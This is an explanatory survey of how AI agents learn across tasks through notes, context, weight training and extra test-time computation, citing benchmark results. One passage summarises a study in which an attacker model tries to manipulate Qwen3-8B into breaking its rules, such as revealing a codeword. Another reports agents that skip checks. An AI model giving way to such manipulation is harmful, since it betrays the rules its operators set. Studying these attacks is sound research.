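None of the purpose-built systems clearly beat keeping the full history, and ACE cost more than three times as much to run. On the radio test, full history raised GPT-5.4's average score from 0.22 to 0.51, whereas ACE left it at 0.22. But full history was not best on every test. Mem0 tied with it on average gain and did better on the database test and on a series of changes to one codebase, perhaps because those depend on looking up particular facts. Sonnet forecast sales best with the notepad. Gemini 3.1 Pro also gained slightly more from a notepad than from its full history, although the difference was within the margin of error.

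Full history also had an advantage because these tests were fairly short. An agent that works for a year would have to summarise or search its history. It is more troubling that the systems learned so little. The best one averaged about a quarter of the possible gain, even though domain experts had checked that each test contained something learnable. On a test about patient survival across 20 clinical studies, no system made much progress.

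### Learning speed in people and models

Wang and colleagues compared models with people at Twenty Questions, in which the player identifies a word from a known list of 157 by asking yes-or-no questions. Players can learn a good strategy, since halving the possibilities every time takes at most eight questions. Three models from 2024 each played five games, wrote themselves advice and played again. Their scores rose by 4% to 6%.

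The gains did not keep growing over 50 games in which the models kept revising their advice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved early, but its lead over the version without memory then narrowed. GPT-4o improved only slightly, starting around the fifteenth game, and DeepSeek-V3 began to decline after five games. Eight students who played 20 games all finished ahead of Claude, the best of the models. People often improved noticeably after a single game.

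In a pilot for this study, short written advice worked better than the full record of past games, the reverse of the usual result in *Continual Learning Bench*. The pilot's models were older and may have used long contexts less well. The game's main lesson also fits in a sentence, so summarising the record lost less useful information.

A result from eight students and one word game is weak evidence, and newer models can learn some games faster than people do. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the aim. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that OpenAI's model needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of the levels, but only when its context was managed in the right way.

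### The same weights with different context management

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to shorten long conversations by "compaction", which summarises older material instead of cutting it off. These are the scores and total costs at three of the six settings for how much the model reasons.

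| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |

The usual comparison is between the best score in each harness, 62.7% and 99.9%. These scores come from different effort settings, but the gap is similarly large when the setting is the same. In *ShellBench*, described earlier, changing the harness moved average scores by only a couple of points, but those were short everyday tasks. Losing track of earlier reasoning lowers scores much more in a long game that the player has to figure out.

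The effort setting also made little difference in the Provider Adapter harness but a large difference in the Standard one, probably because a model that loses its reasoning has to work out the same things repeatedly. On the combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens.

The comparison cannot separate the effect of keeping the hidden reasoning from the effect of compaction, because both changed together. It also doesn't show whether Astra depends on these features more than other models do. If OpenAI trained Astra with them switched on, the Standard harness would put it at a disadvantage that another model might not share. The Standard harness supplied all the information needed to solve each game, so the improvement is better described as drawing out ability the model already had than as adding knowledge. The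 scores also don't show that anything accumulates from one month's work to the next.

An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gained in a similar way. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action, and 38.3% in OpenAI's own run with retained reasoning and compaction. The model also matters a great deal, since Astra scored far higher than Sol. But many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, even though the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the like-for-like figures as 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol.

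Some of these memory features are already in ordinary products. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex compact their context automatically as a conversation grows. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, considered retained reasoning and compaction fair to use in tests because they were general-purpose settings available to all users of OpenAI's programming interface. Separate services such as Mem0 and Spark add a searchable store to an existing agent, and Spark lets many agents share one. Recent agent frameworks also load "skills", files of instructions for a particular kind of work. Compaction keeps one long conversation going, while a shared store can remain in use after the conversation ends and the model that wrote it is replaced.

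### How accumulation fails

Asawa and colleagues often saw agents hold on to an early mistake even after feedback had shown that their answers were wrong. Lessons that start out right can also go out of date. Halfway through the database test, the researchers rename tables and change the format of columns, so a correct note from question 10 may be false by question 30. An agent that has written "this tool doesn't work" may never try the tool again, so it may not find out if the note is wrong.

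The opposite mistake is to read too much into the latest result. In the sales test, an agent scored 0.945 and decided that it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York, so it forecast flat sales of about 230 a year for the next five years. The next score was slightly lower, at 0.936, so it switched to a forecast that rose from 321 to 580. The product's sales in earlier years, which the agent had seen, should have prevented such a large change.

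Notes can also mislead when they don't fit the situation. Over 120 hands of poker, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 times the standard bet when it approached every hand afresh, 340 times with its full history and only 115 times with its notepad. The notepad result may have been lower because the opponent changed its habits four times during the series. "Never bluff, because this player always calls" is excellent advice against one of the opponents but poor advice against another, who folds most hands. In the Twenty Questions study, advice that the models wrote from the rules alone, before playing, lowered their scores by 9% to 48%.

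Summaries lose detail, but longer notes aren't always better. When Zhang and colleagues varied the length of their website guides, success on questions about gaming sites rose from 31% with guides of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 40% with 8,000 to 16,000 and 42% with 16,000 to 32,000, then slipped to 41% with 32,000 to 64,000. They attributed the slight fall to redundant material that distracted the agent. Repeated summarising can do more damage. *Learning on the Job* cites work by Zahn and Chana in which compaction lost 60% of the stored facts and silently dropped constraints on how the agent should behave.

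Old material can take up space needed for new material. A system that retrieves ten notes at a time may retrieve ten outdated versions of a rule and miss the current one. Even when the right note is in the context, the agent may ignore it. In the test on clinical studies, one agent had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients, 28 of which were defined by variables missing from the current study. Its notepad contained relevant evidence from earlier studies, but the agent decided that these 28 groups didn't apply, gave the same estimate for all of them, and scored 0.005.

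Better management of the store can prevent some of this. Spark rejects low-value notes, merges duplicates, lets old notes expire and ranks notes partly by whether earlier users found them helpful. In the bank experiment, agents could save lessons only after a conversation had ended and been judged, so that a confident mistake made mid-task didn't become a rule. Even so, when Mistral Large solved a task with the help of corrections, it solved the same task on the next pass only 65% of the time.

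Another remedy is to train models to take better notes. Zhang and colleagues found that when a Qwen model with 30 billion weights wrote guides before being trained to do so, they slightly lowered its success on one set of website questions, from 22.0% to 19.5%. Guides by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, raised it to 29.9%. They then trained the Qwen model to explore and write, rewarding guides by how much they improved later answers, and its success with its own guides rose to 40.9%. The trained model could do this on unfamiliar sites without further changes to its weights.

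## When does learning require a change of weights?

After an agent finishes a task, its harness can keep a record of the attempt for later use, or a training program can change the model's weights. Mirtaheri and colleagues compared these two ways of learning using the same model, tasks and source of feedback. Keeping past attempts in the context helped far more than training did, and doing both was slightly better still. Other researchers have found the opposite, and differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement.

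### Past attempts compared with training

The model was Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small language model with 9 billion weights. The 109 tasks came from four environments. The agent repaired 22 faults in a Python library, did 21 file-management jobs with simulated apps, took 22 measurements in a text-based laboratory and corrected 44 faulty queries to a financial database. Tasks in the same environment share details that an agent can learn, such as where a function is in the library or how an app's interface works.

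The agent worked through each environment's tasks in random order. It made 16 separate attempts at each new task, and only these counted towards its score. It then learned from the results and practised the same task before moving on. A good score therefore had to come from experience with earlier tasks. This avoids the main weakness of the bank experiment in the previous section, where most of the improvement came from repeating the same tasks.

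To learn through context, the agent read full records of its earlier attempts, up to about 76,000 tokens, before starting a new task. The best version kept one successful attempt per task and stopped adding records when the space ran out. To learn through weights, the agent used GRPO, the kind of reinforcement learning described at the start, to train a LoRA adapter. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights attached to a model whose original weights stay fixed. The table gives average success over five task orders.

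| Environment | No learning | Training only | Past attempts in context | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code repair | 13.4% | 21.8% | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| Apps | 57.7% | 61.3% | 78.2% | 74.5% |
| Laboratory | 15.6% | 31.8% | 53.2% | 58.1% |
| Database | 28.5% | 33.1% | 32.7% | 36.3% |
| Average | 28.8% | 37.0% | 49.4% | 51.6% |

The last step, from 49.4% to 51.6%, is uncertain. The average rose in four of the five task orders, but more than half of the gain came from one of them. The evidence that training adds something is stronger across all the versions, because training raised the average under each of four rules for what to keep in the context. The largest gain was 6.3 points, for a rule that also kept failed attempts.

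Records of past attempts mostly saved the agent from looking up how the environment worked, but the agent also began to skip checks that each new task still needed. On the database tasks, it increasingly submitted a correction without first running a query. In one of the app tasks, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill equally between four people. In one attempt with past records in the context, it asked each of the three roommates for $31.25 and finished without checking. When it was also trained with GRPO, the agent calculated 119/4 = $29.75 and verified the requests before finishing. All 16 of its attempts succeeded, compared with 10 of 16 for context alone.

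A likely reason is that a record of a successful attempt makes a lucky shortcut look as good as careful work. GRPO compares 16 attempts at the same task, so if the careful ones succeed more often, training makes care more likely. Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest something similar, but they did not test it by forcing or preventing checks. Checking doesn't guarantee success. On one database task, every attempt failed whether or not the agent ran a query first, because the grader required the rows in an order the task had not specified.

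Longer series of tasks might favour training more. By the last code-repair task, a context that kept the earliest attempts had room for only about 3 of the 21 previous tasks, and one that kept the latest had room for about 6. An adapter stays the same size however much experience it is trained on. The researchers also retested agents that had learned in both ways on tasks they had already seen, removing one component at a time. In code repair, one such agent solved 43.8% with both components, 32.1% with only the adapter and 23.6% with only the stored attempts. On the app tasks, most of the improvement came from the stored attempts, and the adapter alone was worse than no learning.

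### Why other comparisons disagree

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) found that training worked much better than context for teaching a model to keep its rules under attack. The model, Qwen3-8B, had to obey rules such as always using formal English and never revealing a codeword, while another model posed as a user and tried to make it break them. The attacker had up to three tries per scenario and learned from each. Over 100 scenarios, Qwen3-8B kept to its rules 27.2% of the time with no learning, 24.1% with records of earlier attacks in its context, and 75.2% after training with SDPO, which teaches a model to answer as it would after reading feedback. Those scores include scenarios used in training, but SDPO also did much better on scenarios the model had not yet met, scoring 61.2% compared with 28.3% for context.

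The difference is partly due to what each context contained. Mirtaheri's agent could read its own successful attempts in full. Fallah's model was given the attacker's message, a verdict and a comment, but not its own earlier replies, so it had no examples of a good defence to copy. Its context was also full of text written to make it misbehave, which may have hurt its performance.

The two tasks also call for different kinds of learning. The location of a function is a fact that the agent can look up in an old record and reuse. Resisting manipulation is more like a habit, and it has to work against messages unlike any the model has seen. Fallah and colleagues point out that an attacker needs to find only one weakness, while the defender has to obey all its rules at once, and that each scenario combines the rules in a new way. Examples from earlier scenarios are therefore of limited use.

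Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, studied how the best method depends on what changes. They put Qwen3-8B through several series of training stages, one of which covered tool use, then questions about company finances, then biology. GEPA, a method that repeatedly edits the prompt and keeps the edits that score best, improved finance performance by almost 40% but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. SDFT, which trains the weights but keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour, was the only one of eight methods to finish at or above its starting score in all three subjects.

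SDFT did badly when facts changed. The researchers gave the model facts that differed between monthly copies of Wikipedia and also tested it on facts that had stayed the same. SDFT's score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 out of 1. GEPA learned the changed facts best, but its score on the unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GRPO learned less than GEPA but mostly kept its score on the unchanged facts. When the model had to predict share prices from annual reports, where luck decides much of the reward, GRPO and the methods that edit prompts got worse at predicting later years, while SDFT improved.

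Harrington and colleagues conclude that editing prompts is not enough in most of these settings, but their results are weaker evidence against learning through context in general. GEPA and ACE, the playbook system from the previous section, each keep revising one text and never return to the earlier data, so advice about biology can displace advice about finance. None of the eight methods kept full records and searched them. For facts that change, an agent could look up the current Wikipedia article.

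What a model can infer from information also depends on whether it trained on that information or has it in context. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested this with invented material, including syllogisms such as "All X include Y; all Y include Z; therefore all X include Z". A model trained on the premises did somewhat better than chance at drawing conclusions, while a model with the premises in its context did much better. Context also had an advantage, though a smaller one, when the model had to reverse relations between nonsense words.

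Fine-tuning makes the sentences in the training data more likely, along with others that follow a similar pattern, but it includes no step that derives what those sentences imply. When the premises are in the context, the model can combine them as it answers. Lampinen and colleagues had a model draw inferences in context and added these to the training data, which made fine-tuning work better.

Learning from context therefore seems to work best when the lesson is a fact or procedure that fits in the window and applies directly to the next task, or when the model has to combine several pieces of information. Training works better when the lesson is a general way of behaving that no single example captures. These results all come from small models, and larger ones may be better at drawing general lessons from examples in their context.

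### Training on the task at hand

Test-time training runs gradient descent while the system is in use. The system might train on a document that comes with a question, on a few solved examples, or on its own most common answer to similar questions. It then answers with the changed weights. Lu and Kankanhalli (2026) say in *Agentic-TTT* that the method contributed to AlphaProof's silver-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

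Test-time training can also make a model much worse if the method doesn't suit the task. SEAL, which trains on a document, raised a Qwen model's score on questions about passages from 0.04 to 0.47 in Lu and Kankanhalli's tests. When they applied it to every kind of question, the score in mathematics fell from 0.53 to 0.16. They then trained the model to decide when to use test-time training and which method to use, and its overall score rose from 0.26 to 0.51. The benefit in ordinary use is probably smaller, because they chose mostly questions on which some form of test-time training helped.

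*No Time Like the Present* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that keep training during a single task. Every five steps, the system trains the model to predict a recent piece of text from the task. That text may be the model's own reasoning and actions, in which case each round of training changes the model that produces the text for the next round.

Training an agent to predict its own actions can reinforce mistakes because, unlike reinforcement learning, it involves no check on whether the actions worked. In the toy model from the first section, suppose an agent looking for a mug is equally likely to open the drawer or the cupboard, and it opens the drawer. One training step on that action, with the same step size as before, raises the probability of choosing the drawer again from 0.50 to 0.62. If the agent keeps choosing the drawer, a second step raises the probability to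 0.71 and a third to 0.76, even if the drawer was empty every time.

Wang and colleagues found that repetition in the training text rose early in failed attempts and stayed high, while successful attempts kept producing new text. They therefore give repeated phrases less weight in training. If a phrase has already appeared *f* times, its words count for 1/(1 + *f*) as much as new ones, down to a set minimum. For example, if "open the drawer" has already appeared three times, its words count for a quarter as much as those in a new phrase such as "the mug is on the shelf".

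On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, this raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B from 50.7% to 55.7%. Training on the same text without the remedy reached 53.1%. The gain on a set of software bugs was up to 4.9 points. A smaller Qwen model that initially solved only 1.9% of the household tasks solved less than 6% with any version of the method. Wang and colleagues therefore think that the training mainly preserves the model's existing competence, by keeping it from going astray in a long task, and teaches it little that is new. The system also discards the adapter after each task, so no learning carries over to the next.

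### Moving what is in the context into the weights

Context distillation combines the two ways of learning. A model that has read some notes acts as the teacher, and the same model without the notes is the student. Training adjusts the student's weights until it gives the same answers as the teacher, so it no longer needs the notes.

Take the database from the previous section, where prices for electronics are in cents. With a note saying so, the teacher might divide by 100 with probability *q* = 0.95. Without the note, the student does so with probability *p* = 0.10. A common measure of the difference is

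*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

This is about 2.4 at first and reaches zero when the two probabilities are equal. Each training step changes the student's weights in the direction that lowers it. The teacher's probabilities contain more information than a right-or-wrong label, because they specify how likely *each* possible next word should be.

Distillation saves space in the context. In *HERD* (2026), ACE's playbook added 15,410 tokens to every prompt, while the distilled model needed no extra tokens. But the student may learn to act as though it had the teacher's information. In one method that *HERD* compared, only the teacher saw a plan and a reference answer. By the 25th stage of training, the student nevertheless mentioned a plan or reference answer in 17% of its outputs, and in 84% of those on mathematics problems.

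A subtler form of this problem may explain why SDPO had different results in two of the studies above. SDPO is a kind of context distillation in which the teacher sees a successful attempt or feedback on a failed one. In the tests by Mirtaheri and colleagues, SDPO alone lowered average success from 28.8% to 27.1%, and success on the app tasks from 57.7% to 44.8%. They suggest that a teacher that has seen a solution has less need to explore, so the student learns to skip exploration it needs. In Fallah's experiment, the feedback after a failure was mainly an instruction to put the teacher's rules ahead of the user's requests. A student can copy that behavior without the extra information the teacher had.

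### Catastrophic forgetting

Training on something new can destroy what a model learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. For example, the one-weight model *y* = *wx* from the section on reading learned *w* = 2 from the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), so it predicted 6 for an input of 3. If it is then trained on the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6), the slope of the error is (2 − 3) × 1 + (4 − 6) × 2 = −5, and with a step size of 0.2 the new weight is 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 3. The model now predicts 9, because the calculation doesn't use the old pairs. A large network has far more room to store both tasks, but the tasks share weights, so training on one can still erase what the network learned from the other.

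Harrington and colleagues measure forgetting as the average change in a model's score on each task from right after training on that task to the end of the series. A negative result means forgetting. The measure also works for methods that don't change the weights. One of these, GEPA, lost its gains in finance, which was the most severe forgetting in their series of subjects. Freezing the weights preserves what the model knew at release, but later edits to its notes can still erase what it recorded there.

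A model's weights can change without it forgetting what it learned earlier. In *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), a Qwen model with 4 billion weights was trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order. Its score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 33% to 45% during the mathematics stage and continued rising to 57% during the later stages. The four subjects probably share reasoning skills, so this is an easier test than learning unrelated facts. Reinforcement learning may also disrupt a model less than ordinary fine-tuning does. Fallah and colleagues cite evidence that it changes relatively few weights and keeps the model's probabilities closer to their old values.

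Developers can also mix old examples into new training, train only a small adapter or, as in SDFT, use the earlier version of the model as a teacher. All of these limit how much training can change the model, and SDFT's trouble with changed facts suggests that preserving old behaviour can hinder new learning.

### Are notes enough?

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host who often covers AI, argued in a June 2025 essay that written instructions cannot replace practice. In his example, a child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, hearing the sound and adjusting. Suppose instead that the teacher sent each student away after the first mistake and wrote instructions for the next student. Patel thinks no student would learn to play well this way, however much the instructions improved. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a forum post, notes that the lack of continual learning was Patel's first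 reason for expecting human-level AI later than many people at leading AI companies do.

The argument is strongest for skills that are hard to put into words. One example is the pattern in DNA sequences described earlier, which a language model mostly failed to learn from examples in its context. Fallah's results also support the argument, because the model read plenty of advice about resisting attacks and did no better. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* adds that learning in context probably only recombines ideas the model already has, while changing the weights could form new ones.

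Keeping experience in context also takes far more memory than storing it in weights. In *What I've been thinking about this weekend*, Patel calculates that Llama 3 70B uses 320 kilobytes of memory for each token in its context, about 35 million times the 0.075 bits its weights take up for each token of training data. A context of a million tokens would occupy about 320 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the weights. But Patel also observes that models learn from far fewer examples in context and can use the information more flexibly.

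*Prosaic Continual Learning*, another forum post, argues that better notes and longer contexts will be enough for most practical purposes. At the end of a task, the model writes a few short memories that stay in its context, and detailed documentation that it can look up when needed. In the post's made-up example, a model has a window of a million tokens and needs half of it for the current task. If it adds 10,000 tokens of memories a day, the remaining space lasts 50 days, or 500 days if it adds only 1,000. By then the developer may have released a better model to take over the notes and condense them.

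On this view, memory has worked poorly so far because models are bad at judging what a fresh copy of themselves would need to know. Developers can train that skill directly by rewarding notes according to how well a later copy does with them. In the previous section's example of website guides, such training roughly doubled a model's success, which is early evidence that this works. The post also argues that people need lasting changes in their brains because they can hold so little in mind at once, a limit that matters much less for a model with a very large context. And notes are easier to keep than personalised weights, which a company would have to retrain for every new model.

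The saxophone comparison understates how much a current agent can keep from earlier attempts. In the study by Mirtaheri and colleagues, agents had full records of their own successful attempts, which are more like recordings of one's own practice than a page of advice, and they gained more from those records than from training. An agent can also practise within a task until its context runs out. But *Prosaic Continual Learning* concedes that an agent that relies on notes does not become more intelligent until the next model arrives. It claims that most jobs depend on information about a particular company or project, and that a new model every few months will supply whatever else is needed.

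Whether that is right depends on how much of the work consists of skills that notes can't convey, and on how well notes continue to work over months. Existing experiments provide little evidence on the second point, since the longest series that Mirtaheri and colleagues ran had 64 tasks. Changing the weights for each customer is also expensive, because companies keep costs down by processing many users' requests together with one shared set of weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* therefore predicts that weight updates will first be used where many people can share one, or where a large company can afford its own.

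The two positions differ less as new models come out more often. *Prosaic Continual Learning* points out that if the gap between versions shrank from 50 days to an hour, with each version inheriting the lessons of the last, the result would be hard to distinguish from continual learning in the weights. Patel has imagined a slower form of this process, in which a customer uses an AI system for a month of real work and then sends the developer a report on its performance.

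## How does spending more computation on a problem improve the answer?

Notes and training both carry lessons from one task to the next. A model can also do better on a single task, with the same weights and no new information, by using more computation. It can reason serially, writing out intermediate steps that each build on the earlier ones, or it can attempt the whole problem many times in parallel, which gives it more chances to reach a right answer.

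### Why written steps help

Suppose a text describes 200 moves that each rearrange a row of five coloured cups. A model that has to name the final order immediately must work it out in one pass through its layers. The number of layers is the same for 200 moves as for two, and each layer can use only what the layers below have computed, so the model can do a great deal of work in parallel but only a limited amount in sequence. If it writes down the order of the cups after every move, it can read the previous order from the text and has to work out only one move at a time.

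*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can use *T* written steps to compute anything that a circuit of *T* logic gates can. Without written steps, it can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can handle however long the input is. Working out the result of a long series of rearrangements of five objects probably falls outside this class, although nobody has proved it. The researchers also trained small transformers on three tasks that seem to need serial work, including combining rearrangements. A few layers were enough when the models wrote out steps, but without them the models needed a very large number of layers or failed completely.

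The benefit depends on the number of steps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that, for an input of *n* tokens, about *n* steps let a transformer follow any process with a fixed number of possible states, such as the order of the cups. If the number of steps can grow as a power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. A number of steps proportional to log *n*, say ten for an input of a thousand tokens, adds little. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer with so few steps stays within TC⁰, whereas letting the number of *layers* grow with log *n* probably takes it further. With no limit on its steps, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, and so any computer program, according to the overview *On the Expressive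 Power of Transformers* (2026).

These theorems concern idealised transformers with well-chosen weights, which training may not find. Merrill and Sabharwal expect that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps would take too much computation in practice.

In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) tested how much serial work helps by giving small transformers two separate mazes and asking which of two exits was connected to the starting point. Some of the models had trained on shortest routes, others on records of a full search with all its dead ends. In the largest mazes, the models that wrote out a full search always found a valid route, while those that tried to write the shortest route almost never did. The shortest-route models could not tell which turning was right, so they guessed at each junction, with a 1 in 768 chance of guessing right all the way.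 An even chance of at least one success would take about 530 short attempts, and each extra level of the maze multiplies that number by four. The researchers designed these mazes to require serial work, so most real problems will show a smaller difference. Even in these mazes, once the written searches were long enough, making extra attempts took less computation than lengthening the searches for the same improvement.

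### More attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one is right is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With a 2% chance per attempt, ten attempts give an 18% chance of at least one right answer, and 100 attempts give 87%.

A model's coverage is the share of problems it solves at least once over repeated attempts. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of a set of software bugs with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27% of a set of maths problems with one attempt at each and 57% with 10,000.

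The formula would have predicted nearly 100% for Pythia if every problem had been equally hard. In practice, extra attempts quickly solve the easier problems, leaving those where *p* is close to zero. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves maths problems 27% of the time on average. If they were all equally hard, its coverage after ten attempts would be 96%. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

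Brown and colleagues found that coverage often follows a curve of the form *c* ≈ e^(*ak*^*b*), where *k* is the number of attempts and *a* and *b* are constants for a given model and set of problems. Fitting this curve to the two figures for software bugs gives coverage of about 32% at 10 attempts, 50% at 100 and 65% at 1,000. Over this range, each tenfold increase in attempts, and so in computation, adds roughly 16 percentage points.

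Coverage can also overstate a model's ability on multiple-choice questions. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation with Evolving In-Context Demonstrations*, the model's coverage of hard science questions rose from 65.2% with one attempt to 85.9% with eight. These questions normally have four options, and eight blind guesses would include the right answer 90% of the time. The researchers also needed the answer key to identify the correct attempts.

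### Choosing among the attempts

A user without an answer key needs some way to pick one answer. Take 100 attempts with a 2% chance each, so that about 2 are right and 98 are wrong. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and also 5% of the wrong ones. It accepts the 2 right answers and about 5 wrong ones, so the share of accepted answers that are right is

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.29

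Iyengar gives an exact formula for a system that submits one of the accepted answers at random. Here the verifier accepts 6.9% of attempts, and 29% of those are right, so the chance of submitting a right answer after *k* attempts is 0.29 × [1 − (1 − 0.069)^*k*].

| Attempts | At least one is right | The submitted answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 15% |
| 100 | 87% | 29% |
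| 1,000 | almost 100% | 29% |

The flawed verifier does little harm when there are few attempts, but with many it limits accuracy to a level that further attempts cannot raise. This limit is lower for harder problems. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of being correct instead of 2%, only 2% of the answers the same verifier accepts are correct. For even half of them to be correct, it would have to accept only 0.1% of wrong answers instead of 5%.

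Majority voting picks the most common answer, so it needs no verifier. If the right answer turns up in 30% of attempts and no wrong answer in more than 10%, a vote over 100 attempts will almost certainly pick the right one. But if the right answer turns up in 2% of attempts and some wrong answer in 10%, the vote will usually be wrong, and more attempts make a wrong result more likely. Voting can therefore make a model more consistent, but it cannot pick out a rare right answer as a good verifier can. It also works only when answers are easy to compare, which is a problem for programs because two correct ones seldom match line for line.

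Brown and colleagues measured the difference on maths problems with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, coverage, the share of problems with at least one right answer, rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. The best result from choosing an answer by voting or with a reward model (a model trained to score answers) rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Even with 10,000 attempts, these methods chose a wrong answer to more than half the problems.

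### Search and revision

Tree search applies the same choice to single steps. The model proposes several next steps, a verifier scores them, and the model continues only from the best. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right a quarter of the time. On average, one complete attempt in 4⁵ = 1,024 succeeds. With a verifier that always recognises a right step, the model needs an average of four tries per step, or 20 proposed steps in all. But if the verifier picks the right step only 80% of the time, the chance of getting through all five is 0.8⁵, or 33%.

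Revision is mainly serial. The model reads its previous answer, writes a better one, and repeats. A system can also run several chains of revisions in parallel and have a verifier choose among their results.

Snell (2026), in *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time*, compared these methods using a PaLM 2 model. Beam search, a tree search that keeps the best few partial solutions, did better than choosing among complete answers when the budget was small, but worse when it was large. On easy problems, more search sometimes lowered accuracy because it found steps that the verifier scored highly but were wrong. Revision worked best on easy problems when the model used the whole budget on a single chain of revisions. Harder problems needed a mixture of long chains and fresh starts, probably because revising a solution doesn't help much if its basic approach is wrong. By choosing the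 method according to difficulty, Snell matched the results of plain repeated sampling with as little as a quarter of the computation.

No fixed rule for splitting computation between attempts and checks seems to work everywhere. Iyengar tested a planner that first measures the models and the verifier on a small set of problems with known answers, then decides how many attempts and checks to run. It came within 0.8 percentage points of the best possible split, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

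Serial reasoning also makes the user wait, since each step needs the one before, whereas parallel attempts can run at the same time. Snell proposes "sleep-time compute" as a partial remedy. The model studies a document before anyone asks about it and saves its conclusions, so it can answer later questions with less computation. This is useful when many questions concern the same document or are easy to predict. On a set of software tasks, it helped when the computation budget was small, but ordinary reasoning did better when the budget was large.

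Agents are harder to improve with these methods because each attempt involves many actions. *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) tested several of these methods on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that require web searches and work with files. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, a model without trained reasoning.

| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 55.8% |
| Four attempts, majority vote | 56.8% |
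| Four attempts, a model scores each one separately | 59.4% |
| Four attempts, a model compares them all | 63.0% |
| Four attempts, counting any right answer (coverage) | 69.1% |

Comparing the attempts side by side captured a little over half of the possible gain, and voting captured almost none. Searching step by step did worse than comparing finished attempts. Beam search reached 57.0%, and a more elaborate tree search stayed at 55.8%, apparently because the verifier judged unfinished work poorly. One point is only about two tasks, so the smaller gains may be chance.

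### Training models to reason at length

Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting in 2022. They put examples with worked steps in the prompt, and the model then wrote out its own steps. In the same year, Kojima and colleagues found that the instruction "let's think step by step" could be enough without examples. Li and colleagues note that even examples with incorrect steps helped, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from the extra computation rather than from what the examples teach. Studies of repeated sampling, such as the one by Brown and colleagues, followed in 2024. That September, OpenAI presented o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1 followed in 2025.

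Reinforcement learning taught these models to use the extra computation, and the maze experiment shows on a small scale how this can happen. Letting the models trained on direct routes write more soon stopped helping, because their training had not covered what to do after a wrong turn. But occasionally one backtracked and found the exit. The researchers had such a model attempt 500,000 mazes, kept the attempts that contained a valid route, and trained the model further on those. After four rounds, its success on medium-sized mazes had risen from 21% to 92%, and its written searches had become longer. *Let Me Think!* compares this to how DeepSeek-R1's reasoning lengthened during training.

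The gain from an older model to o1 therefore came largely from gradient descent. When the same reasoning model does better with a larger computation budget, its weights have not changed. GPT-6 Astra improved in this way on ARC-AGI-3, scoring higher at higher effort in the Standard harness.

### What a budget buys on unsolved problems

Open mathematical problems are a good test of what extra reasoning can achieve, because the model can't have memorised the answers. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a set of 68 unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them for their difficulty and interest. A model has to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A proof checker, which is about as close to a perfect verifier as exists, then checks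 it automatically. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 or 72 hours, whichever came first.

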